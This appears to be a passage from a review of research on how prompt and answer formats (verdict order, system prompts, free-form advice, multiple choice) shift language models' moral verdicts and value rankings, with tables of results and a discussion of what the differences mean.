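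The researchers next kept the text fixed and changed the instructions. In the verdict-first version, which they had used so far, they told the model to give a label and then a one-paragraph explanation. The explanation-first version reversed that order. For the system-prompt version, they moved the instructions into the system message, a separate text that developers use to tell a model how to behave. The free-form version contained only the story. The narrator usually asked whether they had been wrong, but the prompt included no instruction to act as a judge and no list of verdicts.

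The table shows how often each model's verdict on an unaltered post differed from its verdict-first answer. For comparison, the second column shows how often a model failed to give the same verdict three times in a row when nothing had changed.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Explanation first | System prompt | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
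| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Moving the same labels and definitions into the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, ten times as many as changed when it answered the original prompt again. The order of the verdict and the explanation also affected how the models assigned blame. They blamed exactly one side in 71.0% of verdict-first answers and 67.2% of explanation-first answers, perhaps because a model that has just described both sides is less likely to blame only one. They blamed exactly one side most often, in 78.8% of answers, when the labels and definitions were in the system message.

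The free-form version made the largest difference. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdict-first answers but only 9.2% of free-form replies. Another 21.0% of free-form replies gave no verdict, compared with 0.2% of explanation-first answers and 2.0% of system-prompt answers. Most free-form replies offered support and practical advice.

These figures come from a sample that van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced to contain equal numbers of four verdicts, using GPT-4.1's first answers, so the 38.2% is not the share of ordinary posts in which a model would blame the narrator. The free-form version also removed several things at once, including the list of verdicts, their definitions and the instruction to judge, so the experiment can't show which of these had the most effect.

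The free-form replies also had no labels, so GPT-4.1 mini sorted them into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6), and less well with the model. In this sample, which was weighted toward ambiguous replies, the model assigned "no verdict" to 40% and the people assigned it to only 15–19%. The true share of free-form replies without a verdict is therefore probably well below 21.0%.

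The fall in blame looks more reliable. Even if every reply sorted as "no verdict" had blamed the narrator alone, the share would have been 30.2%, still below 38.2%. People and the model also agreed much better on the simpler question of whether a reply found any fault with the narrator (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90).

The labelled versions moved in the same direction. Across all the changes in instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from finding fault with the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. Without the free-form replies, the numbers are 940 and 295. The lack of labels therefore can't fully explain the effect, part of which may come from the verdict-first prompt being unusually harsh.

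All four models came out before late 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. These models changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time overall, so longer reasoning didn't remove the problem.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

An answer format could also change which values a model puts first. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* with ConflictScope, a system that writes scenarios in which two chosen values conflict. A model either picks from listed actions or replies freely to a user's message, and the system ranks the values the model supported.

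The models favoured protective values, such as harmlessness, more in multiple choice than in open replies, where they moved towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy. In the nurse's case, a model might choose "withhold the frightening details" from a list, but share them with a patient who wrote to it and asked. A company that relied on the multiple-choice result could overestimate how cautious its chatbot will be. The ranking was also fairly easy to influence, since adding a detailed order of values to the system prompt improved the match with a target ranking by 14%.

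An answer's length may matter as well as its openness. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared short and long answers from five families of small models, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has a terminal illness and is deciding whether to announce it on social media. For the short answer, a model chose whether she should, and the researchers inferred its priorities from the values behind each choice, such as honesty or privacy. For the long answer, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its most important values. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument.

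The two sets of priorities were only weakly related, with correlations roughly between −0.1 and 0.2 when the models wrote ten arguments. The training that turns a raw model into a chatbot improved the match a little. In a smaller test, models with about 70 billion parameters did no better.

However, the long answers also agreed poorly with one another. When a model wrote ten arguments several times, the average correlation between the priorities in any two attempts was about 0.4 at best. A measure that noisy would correlate weakly with almost any other measure, even one of the same priorities. The order of arguments is also a debatable measure of importance, because a writer may open with the most familiar point or save the strongest for last. The study is good evidence that a short test won't predict what comes first in a long answer, but weaker evidence that the model's values have changed.

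Chetvergov and colleagues compared three formats using the same 5,144 situations. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose one response from a pair, and wrote their own. In the 17 set-ups with usable data, a model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting equal ratings as half. The researchers also ranked ten basic values for each model and format. The table shows how closely the rankings matched.

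| Formats compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

The two fixed formats agreed with each other most, but they shared the same listed responses. The figures are exploratory because no model gave enough free answers with clearly identifiable values to meet the researchers' own standard.

A further test suggests one reason for the gap. The researchers added each model's free answer to the choices and had the model compare it with the listed responses. On a scale from −1 (always the listed response) to +1 (always its own), the median score was 0.79. So the response the models would have chosen was often missing from the list, as with the people whose answers about jobs didn't fit the survey's categories, and the models weren't simply choosing one way and writing another. But style may also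 have led the models to favor their own answers, whatever values those answers expressed.

### Three explanations for the differences

A fixed answer may reveal a settled leaning that the model hedges in free text. The format may instead produce an answer when the model has no leaning. Or the model may lean differently in different settings, in which case a questionnaire mostly shows how it answers questionnaires. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test.

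| Change to the test | Hidden leaning | Answer created by the format | Leaning that depends on the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Same answer | Often a different answer | Same answer |
| Ask for a decision in free text | Same answer | No reliable match | May differ |
| Ask for advice without requesting a verdict | Same leaning in softer words | No clear leaning | May differ, but stays similar when repeated |

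The best evidence for hidden leanings comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty moral dilemmas. A model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". If it answers "yes" to both, it may favour the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. To find out which, Huang separately varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer words. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer words and the order of the options. Several of the newest models passed when the question was reversed, but still favoured one verdict, a leaning that the reversal had hidden.

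Huang also had models write their decisions in free text, which another model then converted into verdicts. These verdicts closely matched the models' positions on a separate graded scale (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore seem to have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas once the effects of the format are removed. But they still had to make a decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would take the same positions when giving ordinary advice.

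In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both hidden leanings and created answers. They ranked 16 values twice for each of 24 models, once from the model's comparisons of pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness against privacy, and once from its choices between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. The two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2 when every answer was a forced choice. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas.

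The forced choices in the dilemmas can't have been arbitrary, because they matched the preferences the model expressed when it was free not to express any. In the abstract comparisons, however, the forced answers had mixed real preferences with near-guesses. Models used the two extra answers in 48.2% to 100% of these comparisons, although they may have done so partly because those answers were offered.

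When models could use the extra answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. These models may still have had preferences, because Mahajan and colleagues left out the neutral answers when ranking the values. The 16 values make 120 pairs, so a model that was neutral on 90% of them would leave only 12 comparisons, too few to rank all 16 values reliably.

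Created answers are the most likely explanation when the order of the options changes the result, as with Llama 3.1 70B's views on work and leisure. They don't explain the Reddit verdicts as easily, because GPT-4.1 wasn't picking at random. Under one set of instructions, it gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, but 47% of its verdicts changed when it gave free-form advice.

Hedging could explain part of that change. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the sorting model to count blame of the narrator even when a reply was sympathetic, so softer wording alone shouldn't have removed so much of it. More plausibly, the models behaved differently as judges and as advisers. People often do the same. A friend who would privately call someone selfish may still talk mostly about how to apologise. It would have helped if the study had reported how stable the free-form verdicts were when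 repeated.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people are likely to use them and limiting claims to the settings tested. This seems right for most claims about a product. A chatbot that gives personal advice needs a test with realistic requests for advice. A fixed-answer test is realistic for a model that approves or rejects content for a website, because that model already works with fixed labels.

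This view risks excusing any inconsistency by calling each prompt a new setting. A developer might want a model to behave differently when judging a stranger than when advising a user. But a model's view of work and leisure shouldn't depend on which answer is listed first, and if it does, there is a fault in the test or the model.

### The case for fixed answers

Fixed answers make very large comparisons possible. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used 242 items from the World Values Survey to compare 106 models in many contexts. This took about 31.8 million queries, or roughly 300,000 per model, far more answers than anyone could read as free text. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, though it accepts that the fixed format doesn't capture the full richness of an open answer. It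 also cites earlier evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across several questionnaires.

Asking every model the same question doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, five models answered the same questionnaire, but nearly half of the pairwise rankings reversed in another language. A ranking of models is more convincing if it holds across several orders, wordings and languages.

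Researchers still have to sort free-text answers into categories, and the results depend on the method they use. Chetvergov and colleagues used five automatic methods to identify values in the same free-text answers. One method found a value in 53.1% of the answers, and the other four found one in 96–97%. Two of the methods picked the same leading value only 31% of the time. A researcher who switched from multiple choice to free text could therefore remove the effects of the fixed options but introduce effects from the sorting method.

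Sorting free-text replies works much better when each reply takes a clear side. In Röttger and colleagues' essays, GPT-4's labels matched the human ones in at least 99% of cases, and two families of models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions in Huang's experiment. Asking for a clear decision makes the text easier to sort but discourages qualified answers, which are a main reason for using free text.

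*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, combines the two formats by asking open questions and matching the replies to multiple-choice options. This keeps the model's reasoning available, although the score still depends on the list of options. Researchers with a limited budget could instead give every model the fixed questions in several orders, and ask open versions of a random sample of those questions. If they publish the open replies, others can sort them again with better categories, which they can't do with multiple-choice answers alone.
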